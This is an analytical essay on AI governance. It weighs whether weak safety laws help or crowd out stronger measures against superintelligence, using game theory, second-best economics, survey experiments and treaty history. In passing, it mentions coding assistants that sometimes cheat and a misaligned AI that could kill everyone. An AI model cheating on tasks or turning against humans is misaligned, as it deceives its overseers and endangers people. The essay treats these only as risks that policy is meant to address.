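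The draft therefore prohibits any training run above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in the FRONTIER Act. By 2025, about 30 models had already exceeded ten times the draft's limit. Governments would have to move any cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (worth roughly $500,000 in total in 2025) into monitored facilities. MIRI considers limits on large training runs "a solid start", but better algorithms and chips keep reducing the computing power that a dangerous system needs, so the draft also restricts some research. Because countries that refuse to join could also build superintelligence, the draft allows members to respond to credible evidence of an attempt with sanctions and, in an emergency, with targeted cyber or military attacks.

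Amadori, in *The Three Filters*, an essay from June 2026, sets three tests for any plan to survive superintelligence. Amadori works for ControlAI, a group that campaigns against building it, but offers the essay as a personal view. A plan has to pass all three:

- **It must prevent all-out war between nuclear superpowers.** A government that expects a rival to reach superintelligence first would see its own end coming. It might attack the rival's electrical grid, support a coup or invade.
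- **It must prevent a misaligned AI from killing everyone.** Competition pushes companies to make their systems just safe enough to use. Engineers will put up with a coding assistant that sometimes cheats, as long as they usually catch it, but the same tolerance could be fatal once AI systems do most AI research.
- **It must prevent a "nightmare singleton".** This is a permanent world dictatorship by whoever controls the first superintelligence. Making the system obedient does not help here, since an obedient system would serve the dictator.

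The same pressure to cut corners affects all three. Each actor can reason that cutting one more corner probably won't make the difference between survival and catastrophe but will bring an advantage over competitors. Amadori calls any plan that gives way to this pressure "completely useless", and adds in a note that it is worse than useless if it takes up money and attention. The only remedy Amadori accepts is global coordination to stop or slow progress, together with widespread public understanding of the danger.

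Amodei's aviation-style testing would not meet these criteria as a complete plan. It might catch a misaligned model before release, but it would not stop China from fearing an American lead, or a government from seizing a well-behaved system. This is a fair objection to presenting testing as enough, but a weaker one to passing a testing law, which can be one part of a larger plan. The essay itself acknowledges that other approaches to building superintelligence safely would become much more feasible once countries had stopped racing.

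The part's value alone depends on how likely the world is to pass the other filters. Suppose testing raised the chance of passing the second filter from 10% to 40%. If the chances of passing the other two were 50% each, and again independent, the chance of survival would rise by 7.5 points. If they were 5% each, it would rise by less than a tenth of a point. Calling the part useless therefore requires near-certainty that war or dictatorship would follow, and the evidence for that is thin. Amadori calls it a fool's errand to predict exactly how a losing superpower would react, yet is very confident that it would commit open acts of war.

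### A trap with five conditions

*The Tragedy of Productivity* (Dasdan, 2025), a preliminary working paper, puts the argument about competition into game theory. It describes a trap with five conditions: several actors make decisions independently; each chooses between restraint and racing, and racing harms the others; each does better by racing, whatever the others do; everyone would be better off if all held back than if all raced; and nobody can easily enforce restraint. When all five hold, rational actors race even though they understand the danger.

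Dasdan then tests six proposals for AI and finds that each leaves at least part of the trap in place.

| Proposal | Why it does not end the race, according to Dasdan |
|---|---|
| Voluntary self-regulation | A company that holds back loses ground to its rivals |
| International treaties | Countries cannot reliably verify what others do with software |
| Safety research | Even perfectly aligned AI gives its owner an advantage |
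| National regulation | Developers move to less cautious countries |
| Limits on computing hardware | Better algorithms reduce the hardware needed |
| Monitoring of energy use | Data centres use electricity for many other purposes |

Dasdan argues that an international consortium, hardware tracking, profit sharing and safety research are partial solutions that would leave the trap "substantially intact" even in combination. As evidence, Dasdan cites the 2023 open letter calling for a pause in AI development, which thousands of people signed but which produced no pause. Another example is OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit and restructured twice so it could raise more money.

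This is good evidence that appeals alone do not stop a race. But the paper's conclusion is about the incentive to race, and companies can race with better or worse safeguards. If each of the four developers in the example cut its risk from 5% to 1%, they would still be racing under the same incentive, but the total risk would have fallen by almost four fifths.

The framework also leaves more room for partial measures than the conclusion suggests. If all five conditions are necessary, a measure that removed only one of them would end the trap. Dasdan accepts that the conditions vary in strength and that some coordination may succeed where they are weak. Firms face a similar trap over working hours, the paper's other main example, but European labour rules have kept hours below those in the United States, with some drawbacks.

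Dasdan deserves credit for naming events that would prove the theory wrong. One is a verifiable voluntary pause on advancing AI capabilities that lasts at least twelve months and includes the major developers. Anthropic's six-week delay is much too short to count.

In *Taking control*, Miotti (2023) calls voluntary company commitments an "inappropriate and insufficient response" to the risk of extinction. An insufficient response can still do some good, so "inappropriate" is the more serious criticism. Miotti's alternatives include a worldwide cap on the computing power used to train a model and a multinational consortium to oversee advanced AI.

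Yet the groups that want a halt expect to reach it through smaller steps. In the path MIRI sketches towards its agreement, the United States and China first promise not to use AI for attacks such as those on critical infrastructure, and each begins to track chips at home. Then they set up secure channels between officials, notify each other of major training runs, and develop voluntary commitments and disclosures. They negotiate verifiable limits only after that. MIRI's earlier research agenda, *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, favours building an "Off Switch", the technical and legal machinery for restricting dangerous AI, before any halt begins. ControlAI's *The Direct Institutional Plan* has individual countries pass their own rules first and then press for a treaty.

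None of these early steps would be enough to prevent superintelligence, so they all fail by the full-solution standard. Even the strictest critics propose them for what they prepare, and so judge their own proposals by the trajectory standard. They would be inconsistent if they refused to apply it to other people's laws, although they can still argue that a particular law prepares for nothing.

### When nobody knows where the threshold is

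Threshold arguments are most convincing when people know where the threshold is. Suppose protection is scored from 0 to 100, the current score is 20, and catastrophe follows unless the score reaches 80. A measure worth 10 points then achieves nothing by itself.

Nobody knows what level of precaution superintelligence requires. If the required level is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100, a measure that raises precautions from 20 to 30 raises the world's chance of being safe from 20% to 30%. Any single 10-point step may achieve nothing, but each adds 10 percentage points to the chance of safety, as it would if there were no threshold.

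This reply fails if every plausible threshold is far away. If the required level is certainly between 60 and 100, moving from 20 to 30 is again useless. The move has a little value if the required level might be lower. Suppose someone gives a 5% chance to levels spread evenly below 60 and a 95% chance to levels spread evenly between 60 and 100. They should think that moving from 20 to 30 raises the chance of meeting the required level by about 0.8 percentage points, while moving from 60 to 70 raises it by about 24. Anyone who could skip the early steps and start at 60 would therefore be wise to do so.

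Governance measures usually have to be built up in stages, as a bridge does. The early stages are wasted only if the work stops or began in the wrong place. On MIRI's view, better testing of systems built with present methods may be the wrong place to begin, because no amount of testing would make those systems safe. Chip tracking is more promising on this view, because a later halt to AI development would need it.

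### How a partial rule can do harm

A measure that stops short of a threshold wastes effort but may not make the danger worse. In 1956, the economists Richard Lipsey and Kelvin Lancaster published the theorem of the second best, which explains how a partial fix can also do harm.

Suppose an economy produces *n* goods in amounts *x*₁ to *x*ₙ. The function *F*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) gives the community's welfare, and *G*(*x*₁, …, *x*ₙ) = 0 describes what the economy can produce. At the ideal point, *F*ᵢ/*F*ₙ = *G*ᵢ/*G*ₙ for every good *i*, where *F*ᵢ is the extra welfare from a little more of good *i* and *G*ᵢ measures how much productive capacity it takes to make that extra amount. This means that the rate at which people would willingly swap two goods equals the rate at which producers can switch from making one to making the other.

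Now suppose that something, perhaps a monopoly, holds the first pair of goods at *F*₁/*F*ₙ = *k* × *G*₁/*G*ₙ, where *k* is not 1. It is then usually a mistake to satisfy the other equations anyway in order to come as close to the ideal as possible. *The General Theory of Second Best Is More General Than You Think* (Wiens, 2019) explains that the new constraint changes the conditions for all the other goods, so the original conditions are, in Lipsey and Lancaster's words, "in general, no longer desirable".

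Lipsey's *Generality Versus Context Specificity* gives a numerical example with three equally valued goods, which would ideally all be taxed at the same rate. One carries a 10% tax that nobody can remove, which drives buyers towards the other two. The best tax on the second good is then 4.8%, because it offsets part of this shift. Abolishing a 5% tax on the second good would therefore remove a flaw but make people worse off. Abolition would help only if the tax were above 9.8%.

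An AI example is a country whose strict rules push developers abroad. Suppose careful Country A hosts 80 advanced AI projects, each with a 1% chance of a serious accident, and careless Country B hosts 20, each with a 3% chance. The expected number of accidents across both countries is 1.4. Country A then passes a law that halves the risk of every project within its borders.

If ten projects move to Country B to avoid the law, the expected number of accidents falls to 1.25. If twenty move, it rises to 1.5, even though the law works perfectly in Country A. The law reduces expected accidents overall only if fewer than 16 of the 80 projects leave. An official who looked only at projects inside Country A would count the law a success no matter how many left.

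Work can also move from one activity to another. The essay *We're Not Ready* warns that a campaign for a full pause on AI might produce only a partial one. Researchers might move to countries without the pause, or the law might ban large training runs while companies kept improving algorithms, buying chips and refining the models they already had. Progress could then jump when the ban ended or when someone found a method it didn't cover. This is a reason to ask what else developers could do with the same people and chips. A country with most of the world's chips and talent would, however, be harder to leave than the imaginary Country A.

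Weak rules can backfire even when no company moves to avoid them. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (Laufer, Kleinberg and Heidari, 2025) models a developer that brings a general-purpose AI system to some level of safety and a specialist that makes it safer for a particular use, such as medicine. Customers pay more for a safer product, the two companies share the revenue, and each pays for the safety it adds.

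In the simplest version, suppose each unit of safety brings in revenue of 2, which the developer and the specialist split equally, and each company's cost is the square of its own contribution. Without regulation, each contributes 0.5, so the product reaches a safety level of 1 and each company earns 0.75. A law then requires the specialist to deliver a level of at least 0.8. The product is already safer than that, but the developer can now contribute nothing and leave the specialist to reach 0.8 alone. Before the law, the specialist working alone would have stopped at 0.5. The developer's profit rises from 0.75 to 0.8, and the product's safety falls from 1 to 0.8.

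A stricter law can avoid this. If the developer must contribute at least 0.6 and the finished product must reach 1.2, safety rises to 1.2 and each company earns 0.84. Both earn more than they would without a law, because each can rely on the other to do its share. In Laufer and colleagues' more general model, weak rules for the specialist alone can also reduce safety, while well-placed rules for both companies can raise it.

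The state laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to the developers of frontier models, so they don't create this temptation. In one of the paper's illustrations, a rule that applied only to the general-purpose developer slightly raised safety in all three uses of the model. The argument also depends on customers paying for safety. That is plausible for a medical product, but most victims of an AI catastrophe would not be customers.

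The second-best theorem shows that nobody can assume partial reforms help, but not that they usually do harm. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng argued that policymakers who don't know the direction of the best correction should follow the ideal rule anyway. Lipsey replied that Ng's argument supports leaving things as they are on Ng's own assumptions, and creates no presumption either way on more realistic ones. Narrower questions, such as which scheme would cut a given amount of pollution most cheaply, are much easier to answer.

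Wiens adds that the surprises arise only under particular conditions. One is that the parts of the problem affect each other, as they do in Gaus's rugged landscape. A critic of a strict AI law therefore has to say which activities would shift, where they would go, and how dangerous they would be there.

### If AI is a normal technology

All the arguments for demanding a full solution assume that a sudden, irreversible catastrophe is a serious possibility. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, and Sayash Kapoor start from a different assumption in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). In Mounk's interview *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn’t All That Revolutionary* (2026), Narayanan says AI may change the world as much as electricity did, but over decades, because people and organisations need time to put new abilities to use.

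In *At a glance*, an annotated list of their essays, Narayanan and Kapoor write that "there is no capability threshold that will lead to sudden impacts". If they are right, governments can correct mistakes as they go, and policy should be incremental. Drastic measures to control superintelligence could then make things much worse, because they would impose heavy burdens to prevent something that was not going to happen.

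Their main recommendation is resilience, making society better able to prevent, absorb and recover from harm. Their May 2026 follow-up, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute), contrasts this with nonproliferation, which tries to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands. They call nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society.

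Imperfect measures are worth collecting when they form independent layers, because an attack has to get through every layer, whereas a flood needs only one gap in a ring of dykes. If five defences each independently stop 30% of attempted attacks, about 17% of attacks get through. Adding a sixth, equally effective defence reduces that to 12%, while losing one of the original five raises it only to 24%.

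But the layers work much less well when a single successful attack would be a catastrophe. If attackers make 20 attempts against all six defences, there is about a 92% chance that at least one succeeds. That may be tolerable for online fraud but not for an engineered pandemic, where even someone who believes in resilience would want at least one defence that almost never fails.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take advanced AI to be transformative but say that the speed of society's transformation will be limited more by how fast people and organisations change than by progress in capabilities. A run of impressive new models is compatible with this view, so the pace of AI progress does not settle the dispute. *AI Is Not Normal Technology*, a 2026 reply, objects that even if AI's effects are gradual at first, that does not show that AI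 resembles earlier technologies. Its author thinks the policy conclusions may still be correct, but for the opposite reason: AI is so abnormal that slowing the West's defences would be too risky.

The bottlenecks may also delay benefits more than they prevent harm. A hospital that wants to use AI has to change its procedures, train its staff and satisfy its regulators. Someone who wants to use AI to build a weapon can skip most of that, though they would still need materials and practical skill. The normal-technology view is therefore more convincing about jobs and economic growth than about rare disasters that one group could cause.

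The view also doesn't justify complacency about existing policy. The May 2026 essay warned that governments must invest heavily in resilience or be forced into more burdensome and less effective measures. By November, Kapoor and colleagues were calling resilience the most neglected defence. In *AI as Normal Technology*, a set of slides for a World Bank conference, Narayanan had been more relaxed about preparations for catastrophic risk, saying there was work to do "but we're on track".

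People can be unsure whether AI is a normal technology or will progress very rapidly towards superintelligence, as in the *AI 2027* scenario, without trying to merge the two views. Narayanan and Kapoor, who hold the first view, consider a middle ground hard to find (*A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, 2025). Suppose someone gives equal odds to the two worlds in the four-developer example. One company's step then lowers the total risk by about 1.75 points on average, and nearly all of that reduction comes from the safer world. The same step by all four lowers it by about 40 points. If this person had to choose between securing the single step for certain and campaigning for an agreement among all four, the campaign would be better if its chance of success was above 4.4%.

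Narayanan and Kapoor argued in 2024 that probabilities of existential risk from AI are too unreliable to inform policy, so they would distrust this calculation. The result does depend on the starting odds. Someone sure that we are in the safer world should prefer the campaign only if it had at least a 23% chance of success, while for someone sure that we are in the dangerous world, a chance of about 0.1% would be enough.

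## Do weak measures lead to stronger ones or take their place?

Someone who chooses between securing one company's safety step and campaigning for an agreement among all four developers treats them as competing for the same effort. But the two can also affect each other. The step might make the agreement easier to reach by showing that safeguards are affordable, or it might lead governments to think that no agreement is needed.

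In *How valuable are weak AI safety regulations?*, Dickens (2026) considers this question from the viewpoint of someone who wants an international ban on superintelligence until its developers can prove it safe. The essay describes four ways weak rules could reduce the risk of extinction.

Weak measures can reduce risk directly, though only a little. Mandatory testing, for example, has a small chance of catching a catastrophic fault. Weak measures can also give later regulators tools they need, such as the monitoring of developers and chips that a ban would require. If companies must publish test results and the law protects whistleblowers, frightening incidents are more likely to become public before a catastrophe happens. Finally, passing a modest law may make politicians more willing to consider a strict one. Dickens limits this last point to politicians because the public, in Dickens's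 view, already supports strong rules.

Dickens also lists the drawbacks of weak regulation. Working on a weak bill takes time away from a strong one. Legislators may develop "regulation fatigue" and ask why they need more rules when they have just passed some. Slowing AI development delays its benefits, although strong rules would delay them more. Company leaders also argue that regulation could interfere with their own, more sensible precautions, but Dickens finds this hard to believe given their records.

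Dickens looked at the research on whether small changes lead to large ones and found it inconclusive. Strong rules followed weak ones in some cases but not in others. Even when they did, a change in public attitudes might have caused both.

Dickens welcomes weak laws but prefers to spend effort on strong ones, and calls the arguments for this preference "far from definitive". Welcoming the first while working on the second is consistent, because supporting a bill can take very little effort. An organisation that campaigns for a ban could endorse California's SB 53 or New York's RAISE Act with a short statement, and neither bill was competing with a stricter one. But if weak laws cause fatigue, even an endorsement that takes almost no time could do harm, so whether the advice holds depends on how large that effect is.

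### Experiments in which a small policy displaces a large one

Social scientists call it crowding out when a weak measure reduces support for a stronger one, or the chance of getting it. The most direct experiments on it concern climate policy. In 2019 the behavioural scientists David Hagmann, Emily Ho and George Loewenstein published six of them. Most compared a carbon tax of $40 per ton with a much gentler policy, under which the government would require electricity companies to enrol customers in green energy plans unless the customers opted out. Researchers call such a policy a nudge because it changes the default but leaves people free to choose otherwise.

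In the first experiment, 201 Americans imagined they were policymakers. Half could adopt the carbon tax or do nothing, and 70% adopted it. The other half could adopt the tax, the nudge, both or neither, but only 55% adopted the tax.

| Experiment | Participants | Support for the tax alone or first | Support for the tax with the nudge or after it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 201 | 70% | 55% |
| Repeat | 401 | 72% | 63% |
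| Repeat, stressing the tax's cost to consumers | 399 | 46% | 38% |
| Second repeat, stressing the cost | 402 | 45% | 26% |
| Same tax with a nudge about pensions | 400 | 44% | 44% |
| Varying which policy comes first | 409 | 61% | 43% |
| Graduates of a public policy school | 321 | 76% | 59% |

Chance could explain the drop in either of the first two repeats on its own, but the pattern across the experiments is clear. The pension nudge did not reduce support for the carbon tax, whereas it would have if people simply disliked adopting two policies at once. The 641 graduates responded much as the general public did, even though more than half had held jobs in which they influenced public policy. The effect ran in only one direction, since considering the tax first did not reduce support for the nudge.

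The last experiment tested how to prevent crowding out. Support for the tax was 70% when people considered it first and 60% when they considered the nudge first. When the researchers also told people that the nudge would have only a small effect on total emissions, support for the tax rose to 72%. Telling them that the government could use the revenue to lower other taxes raised support for the tax to 73%. Neither message significantly changed support for the nudge, which stayed around 80%.

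This suggests that supporters of a partial AI law can reduce the damage to stronger laws by saying openly how little theirs does. Amodei's remark that disclosure laws "are not enough" is an example. However, the participants heard the correction just before they decided. A legislator who votes on a strict AI bill three years after a weak one may have forgotten any such warning, or may have been elected since. The choices were also hypothetical, so nobody had to pay the tax or answer to voters for it.

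### Does doing something make people feel they have done enough?

The political scientist Seth Werfel found a similar effect when people listed their own energy-saving actions. Japan ran a national campaign to save electricity after the Fukushima nuclear accident in 2011, and about four years later Werfel surveyed some 12,000 people there. Half of them ticked off the actions they had taken during the campaign. The rest either read about the campaign without a checklist or read nothing about it, according to Scientific American's *Small Steps to Save Energy Exhaust Political Will for Bigger Actions*. Those who filled in the checklist were about 13% less likely to support a higher carbon tax.

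Kubota (2017), in *Emphasizing individual solutions to big issues can reduce support for government efforts*, reports that in follow-up surveys Werfel sent the checklist to about 200 people who had not received it the first time. Those who ticked the most boxes turned against government action the most. A checklist with only one very easy action made no clear difference. Werfel's paper, *Household behaviour crowds out support for climate change policy* (2017), suggests that the checklist made individual action seem more important compared with regulation, and energy and the environment seem less pressing.

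Later studies found weaker and more mixed effects. Sparkman, Attari and Weber (2021), in *Moderating spillover*, ran a similar test on 3,182 Americans. Ticking off their green habits slightly reduced people's support for a carbon tax (by 0.16 standard deviations) when they read that individuals would pay it. Support did not detectably drop when they read that industry would pay, or when they wrote a sentence or two about how their habits related to their values.

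In a second study of 1,599 people, 49.8% of those given no task supported the tax, compared with 45% of those who filled in the checklist, a difference that could be due to chance. Support was 57% among people who answered a longer set of questions about their values and identity. Pooling the two studies, Sparkman and colleagues estimated that the checklist alone lowered support by 0.12 standard deviations.

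Other surveys also have conflicting results. Landcare Research's *Crowding out* describes an experiment with 1,846 owners of small rural properties in New Zealand, in which reading about the importance of individual action reduced support for climate policy on farming. But the Institute for Public Relations' *Does personal climate change mitigation behavior influence collective behavior* summarises three American surveys, with nearly 6,000 respondents in total, in which reminders of past action did not make people less willing to act collectively. The reminders even raised support for a carbon tax on companies, while support for one on individuals did not change.

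Who pays seems to matter a good deal. The direct costs of most frontier AI rules fall on a few very rich companies, so voters have less reason to feel that they have already done their share. If that feeling is the main cause of crowding out, then crowding out should be weaker for AI safety than for carbon taxes.

Weak measures might still take the place of stronger ones when companies adopt them voluntarily. In *Does Private Regulation Preempt Public Regulation?*, Malhotra, Monin and Tomz (2018) tested whether firms can use modest voluntary programmes to head off strict laws. They ran experiments on voters, government officials, and environmental activists reached through the bird conservation group Audubon. Fairly modest programmes made all three groups less inclined to seek tougher regulation, and the effect was strongest when every company in the industry took part.

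This is the most worrying of these results for AI, where some critics say company safety frameworks are taking the place of law. It also suggests that a pact covering most of the industry, such as the White House accord, is more likely to displace legislation than one company's promise is. But a weak law, unlike a voluntary programme, can create official posts, legal powers and a duty to report, which might make the next law easier to pass.

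### When a first step builds support

The psychological case for small steps began with a 1966 experiment by Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser. They asked householders in California to put a large, ugly sign saying "Drive Carefully" on their front lawns. Of those who had received no earlier request, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had previously agreed to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Psychologists call this the foot-in-the-door effect, and one explanation is that people who do a small favour start to see themselves as helpful.

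Later research found much smaller effects. Dickens considers a 1983 meta-analysis by Arthur Beaman and colleagues the most rigorous relevant evidence, but warns that the standard of that evidence is low. The meta-analysis had mixed results, some of which showed the opposite effect. Another meta-analysis, *Sequential-Request Persuasive Strategies*, found an average correlation of only 0.17 between a small first request and agreement to the larger one, even under the best conditions. That is roughly equivalent to 58.5% of people agreeing to the large request after a small one and 41.5% agreeing without it.

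In these experiments the same person answers both requests, whereas a legislature may have different members by the time the second bill arrives. Those who voted for the first bill may also have done so in exchange for something else. Although a gap of 17 points could decide a close vote, the experiments show only that people often like to be consistent, which is one of many influences on lawmaking.

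The same meta-analysis covered the opposite tactic of making a huge request, expecting a refusal, and then asking for something smaller. This worked about as well, with a correlation of 0.15, but only when the second request followed quickly. A group that demands a complete halt to AI development might help a testing bill pass by making it look moderate, if the vote comes soon after the demand.

In October 2015, English supermarkets began charging shoppers 5p for each plastic bag. For *The English Plastic Bag Charge Changed Behavior*, Thomas, Sautkina and colleagues (2019) surveyed people in England, Wales and Scotland one month before the charge began, then one and six months after. Wales and Scotland already had charges, so they served as a comparison. Of the 3,066 people who answered the first survey, 1,230 completed all three.

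People in England used far fewer bags within a month of the charge taking effect, and support for it rose in every age, gender and income group. Those whose support increased were also more likely to support a 5p charge on plastic bottles and on heavily packaged products. Thomas and colleagues call this a policy spillover. They point to similar shifts in opinion after other policies took effect, including a congestion tax in Gothenburg and smoke-free workplaces in Ireland.

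The finding about other charges is weaker than the finding about bags because researchers could not randomly assign whose support for the bag charge would grow. Someone who became more worried about plastic that winter, perhaps after seeing a documentary, would probably have become more supportive of all three charges. But unlike participants in the carbon tax experiments, the people in this study lived with a policy and found it less annoying than they had feared. If companies found audits cheaper than they expected, their resistance to further rules might weaken in the same way.

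### How one law can make the next one easier

Public opinion is only one obstacle to strict laws. In 2018 the climate policy researcher Michael Pahle and colleagues argued that governments can choose early policies that can remove later obstacles. They used Germany and California as examples and focused on four obstacles: high costs, opposition from people who would lose, weak institutions, and the temptation for one country to benefit from another's efforts without contributing.

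Germany's renewable energy law of 2000 helped make stronger measures easier to adopt later. It guaranteed the owners of wind turbines and solar panels a fixed price for their electricity for twenty years. This was then an expensive way to cut emissions, so the law might have failed a simple comparison of costs and benefits. But the resulting demand helped manufacturers expand and make panels more cheaply, and the law gave many owners and workers a reason to want it to continue. By the time Germany set more ambitious targets, they cost less to meet and had more supporters.

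California already had an agency with decades of experience regulating air pollution, so it did not need to create one when it set up a carbon market. It linked that market to Quebec's in 2014, a small step towards getting other governments to share the burden.

Weak AI measures could lead to stronger ones in similar ways. Yearly audits could create a profession of AI auditors who would gain from keeping and extending the requirement. Regular reporting could give officials the expertise to write stricter rules, and testing could become cheaper with repetition.

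These processes can also hinder stronger measures. Auditors whose business depends on easy standards might defend a weak rule against a stricter one, and preemption blocks stricter state laws outright. Pahle's approach is still easier to test than Gorz's because it has supporters identify the obstacle their measure would remove, such as a regulator's lack of staff who can evaluate a frontier model.

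### What voters say about AI

The closest evidence on AI comes from a June 2026 poll of 1,007 likely American voters, published in the AI Policy Institute's *The AI Safety Majority* (2026). Respondents chose between pairs of approaches, which included a temporary ban on systems more powerful than today's until research proves them safe, and mandatory safety and security standards.

| Choice | First option | Second option | Not sure |
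|---|---|---|---|
| Ban or no regulation | 63% | 17% | 20% |
| Mandatory standards or ban | 66% | 21% | 13% |
| Mandatory standards or no regulation | 78% | 8% | 14% |

Support for the ban was 63% when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was mandatory standards. The same poll found a smaller shift on data centres, with 57% supporting a local ban if the alternative was a data centre with no AI rules and 38% if it was one with safety requirements.

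The poll shows that most voters prefer standards to a ban, but not that passing standards would make them less willing to accept a ban if the standards failed. Voters had to pick one option from each pair, so even someone who wanted standards now and a ban later had to reject one of them. In Hagmann's carbon tax experiments people could choose both policies, so a drop in support for the stronger policy there is better evidence that the weaker one displaced it.

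The mandatory standards in the poll were also fairly strong, since they would require companies to build in protections against biological weapons and loss of human control. Voters preferred required government review of the most capable models to voluntary review by 65% to 22%, and government-led standards to company-led ones by 62% to 24%. This is some reason to doubt that voluntary promises would satisfy them, although people who say they prefer a law may not push hard for one once a voluntary scheme exists.

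*Governing Artificial Intelligence* (2026) used a conjoint experiment in seven countries, in which respondents compared policy packages with randomly varied features. People who saw AI as a serious risk were more supportive of regulation, as were those who knew more about AI, while trust in technology firms made no significant difference. Preferences about who should regulate varied by country. Brazilians slightly favoured self-regulation by technology firms, while Indians and South Africans had no significant preference.

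Neither survey tested crowding out directly. A direct test would tell a random half of respondents that a disclosure law had just passed, then ask everyone whether they supported mandatory testing. This experiment would be cheap. Adding a third group that was also told how little the law required would show whether Hagmann's remedy works for AI.

### The ozone treaty and the test ban

Experiments measure attitudes over minutes or months, while major regulation can take decades. Two treaties that began as partial measures had very different long-term results.

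The Montreal Protocol of 1987 limited chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the chemicals in refrigerators and spray cans that were destroying the ozone layer. Its original terms required developed countries to freeze their consumption at the 1986 level, then reduce it to 80% of that level starting in 1993 and to half starting in 1998. Those limits alone would only have slowed the build-up of ozone-destroying chlorine in the atmosphere, so the treaty failed the full-solution standard by a wide margin.

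Governments then tightened the Montreal Protocol quickly. In March 1988 a panel of scientists reported that the ozone layer was already thinning, and within days DuPont, the largest CFC producer, announced that it would stop making them. In London in 1990 the parties agreed to phase out CFCs by 2000, and set up a fund to help poorer countries comply. In Copenhagen in 1992 they moved the deadline for developed countries to 1996, while developing countries had until 2010. Every country eventually joined, and scientists now expect the ozone layer over Antarctica to recover in the 2060s.

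The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 also looked like a first step toward a complete ban. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain agreed to stop testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere, in space and under water. Its preamble committed them to seek an end to all tests "for all time". They had tried to negotiate a complete ban but could not agree on how to check for secret underground explosions. The Americans wanted seven inspections a year on Soviet territory, and the Soviets offered no more than three.

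Underground testing, which the partial ban allowed, continued for decades. President Kennedy had promised a vigorous underground programme to win military leaders' and the Senate's support for the ban. In 1974 the two superpowers agreed to limit underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the power of the Hiroshima bomb. The Soviet Union tested until 1990 and the United States until 1992. Governments concluded a comprehensive treaty in 1996, 33 years after the partial one, but it has never entered into force.

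The test ban did well by the improvement standard. The average person's yearly radiation dose from fallout peaked in 1963 and later fell by more than 90%, even though France and China did not sign and kept testing in the atmosphere for years. Yet this success may have weakened the movement for a complete ban. Parents in the 1950s had worried about radioactive strontium in their children's milk and teeth. Once the explosions moved underground, most people had much less reason to think about them.

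| | Montreal Protocol | Partial Test Ban |
|---|---|---|
| Remaining danger | Became more visible after 1987 | Became less visible after 1963 |
| Substitutes | Companies could sell other chemicals | Computer simulation was not good enough until the 1990s |
| Powerful interests | Producers of substitutes gained from a phase-out | Weapons laboratories gained from more testing |
| Checking compliance | A few producers and a visible trade | Hard to tell small tests from earthquakes |
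| Changing the terms | Regular scientific reviews; two thirds of parties could tighten existing limits for all | Any of the three original parties could veto an amendment |

The difference in amendment rules mattered in practice. At a conference in January 1991, a large group of countries tried to turn the Partial Test Ban into a complete ban, but failed when the United States and Britain opposed it. By contrast, no single government could have stopped the ozone treaty's parties from moving up the deadline for phasing out CFCs.

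Still, two cases can't show which of these five differences was decisive, since they all point the same way. A review clause might do little without cheap substitutes, which might have led to a phase-out even without the clause. We also can't be sure that the first treaty helped in either case. The 1988 evidence on ozone would have alarmed governments even if they had signed nothing in 1987, although they would have had to negotiate a treaty from scratch. In 1963, a complete ban was already stuck on inspections, so the partial ban may not have displaced much. The choice of cases also matters, because people remember these two for how differently they turned out.

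Superintelligence research resembles underground nuclear testing in that powerful governments expect to gain from it, those who want its advantages have no obvious substitute, and most of the public cannot see it. A measure that hid the remaining danger, for example by stopping embarrassing incidents in public products while internal research continued, would deserve particular suspicion. An AI law with a scheduled review and a simple way to raise its requirements would be an easy way to copy one of the ozone treaty's useful features.

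### How much crowding out is too much?

A weak measure can be worth having even if it makes a strong one less likely. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 20% with no measure, 19% with a weak one and 5% with a strong one. Suppose also that if the weak measure doesn't pass, the strong one has a 30% chance of following. The average risk is then 0.7 × 20% + 0.3 × 5%, or 15.5%.

If the weak measure passes and the chance of the strong one stays at 30%, the average risk falls to 0.7 × 19% + 0.3 × 5%, or 14.8%. If the weak measure lowers the chance of the strong one to 25%, the average risk is 0.75 × 19% + 0.25 × 5%, or 15.5%, the same as without the weak measure. The weak measure is therefore worth having unless it lowers the chance of the strong one below 25%.

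To find the general rule, let *N*, *W* and *S* be the risk with no measure, with the weak one and with the strong one. Let *p* be the chance of getting the strong measure without the weak one first, and *q* the chance of getting it afterwards. The weak measure reduces the average risk if

(1 − *q*)*W* + *qS* < (1 − *p*)*N* + *pS*.

Subtracting *S* from both sides gives (1 − *q*)(*W* − *S*) < (1 − *p*)(*N* − *S*), and rearranging this gives

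*q* > 1 − (1 − *p*)(*N* − *S*)/(*W* − *S*).

The largest tolerable fall in the chance of the strong measure, *p* − *q*, is then (1 − *p*)(*N* − *W*)/(*W* − *S*). In the example this is 0.7 × 1/14, or 5 percentage points. The table changes one input at a time.

| Change to the example | Tolerable fall, in points | Break-even chance of the strong measure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.0 | 25.0% |
| Weak measure leaves a risk of 19.8% | 0.9 | 29.1% |
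| Weak measure leaves a risk of 17% | 17.5 | 12.5% |
| Weak measure leaves a risk of 15% | All 30 | None |
| Strong measure leaves a risk of 12% | 10.0 | 20.0% |
| Strong measure had a 60% chance | 2.9 | 57.1% |
| Strong measure had a 10% chance | 6.4 | 3.6% |
| Strong measure had a 5% chance | All 5 | None |

"None" means the weak measure is worth having even if it makes the strong one impossible. This happens whenever *p* is no greater than (*N* − *W*)/(*N* − *S*), which is 1/15, or about 6.7%, with the original risks. People who think a strict law or treaty is unlikely should therefore usually accept weak measures. Those who think it is likely have the most reason to worry about crowding out, because they would be giving up a better chance of getting it.

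This may partly answer the question, raised by the law professor Peter Salib in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand* (2025), of why writers who believe that AI could cause disasters, and who favour regulation in principle, so often oppose the targeted bills on offer. Their opposition is consistent if a much better bill is likely and the present one would seriously damage its chances. If they think the better bill is very unlikely, they need another objection, such as that the present bill would do harm by itself.

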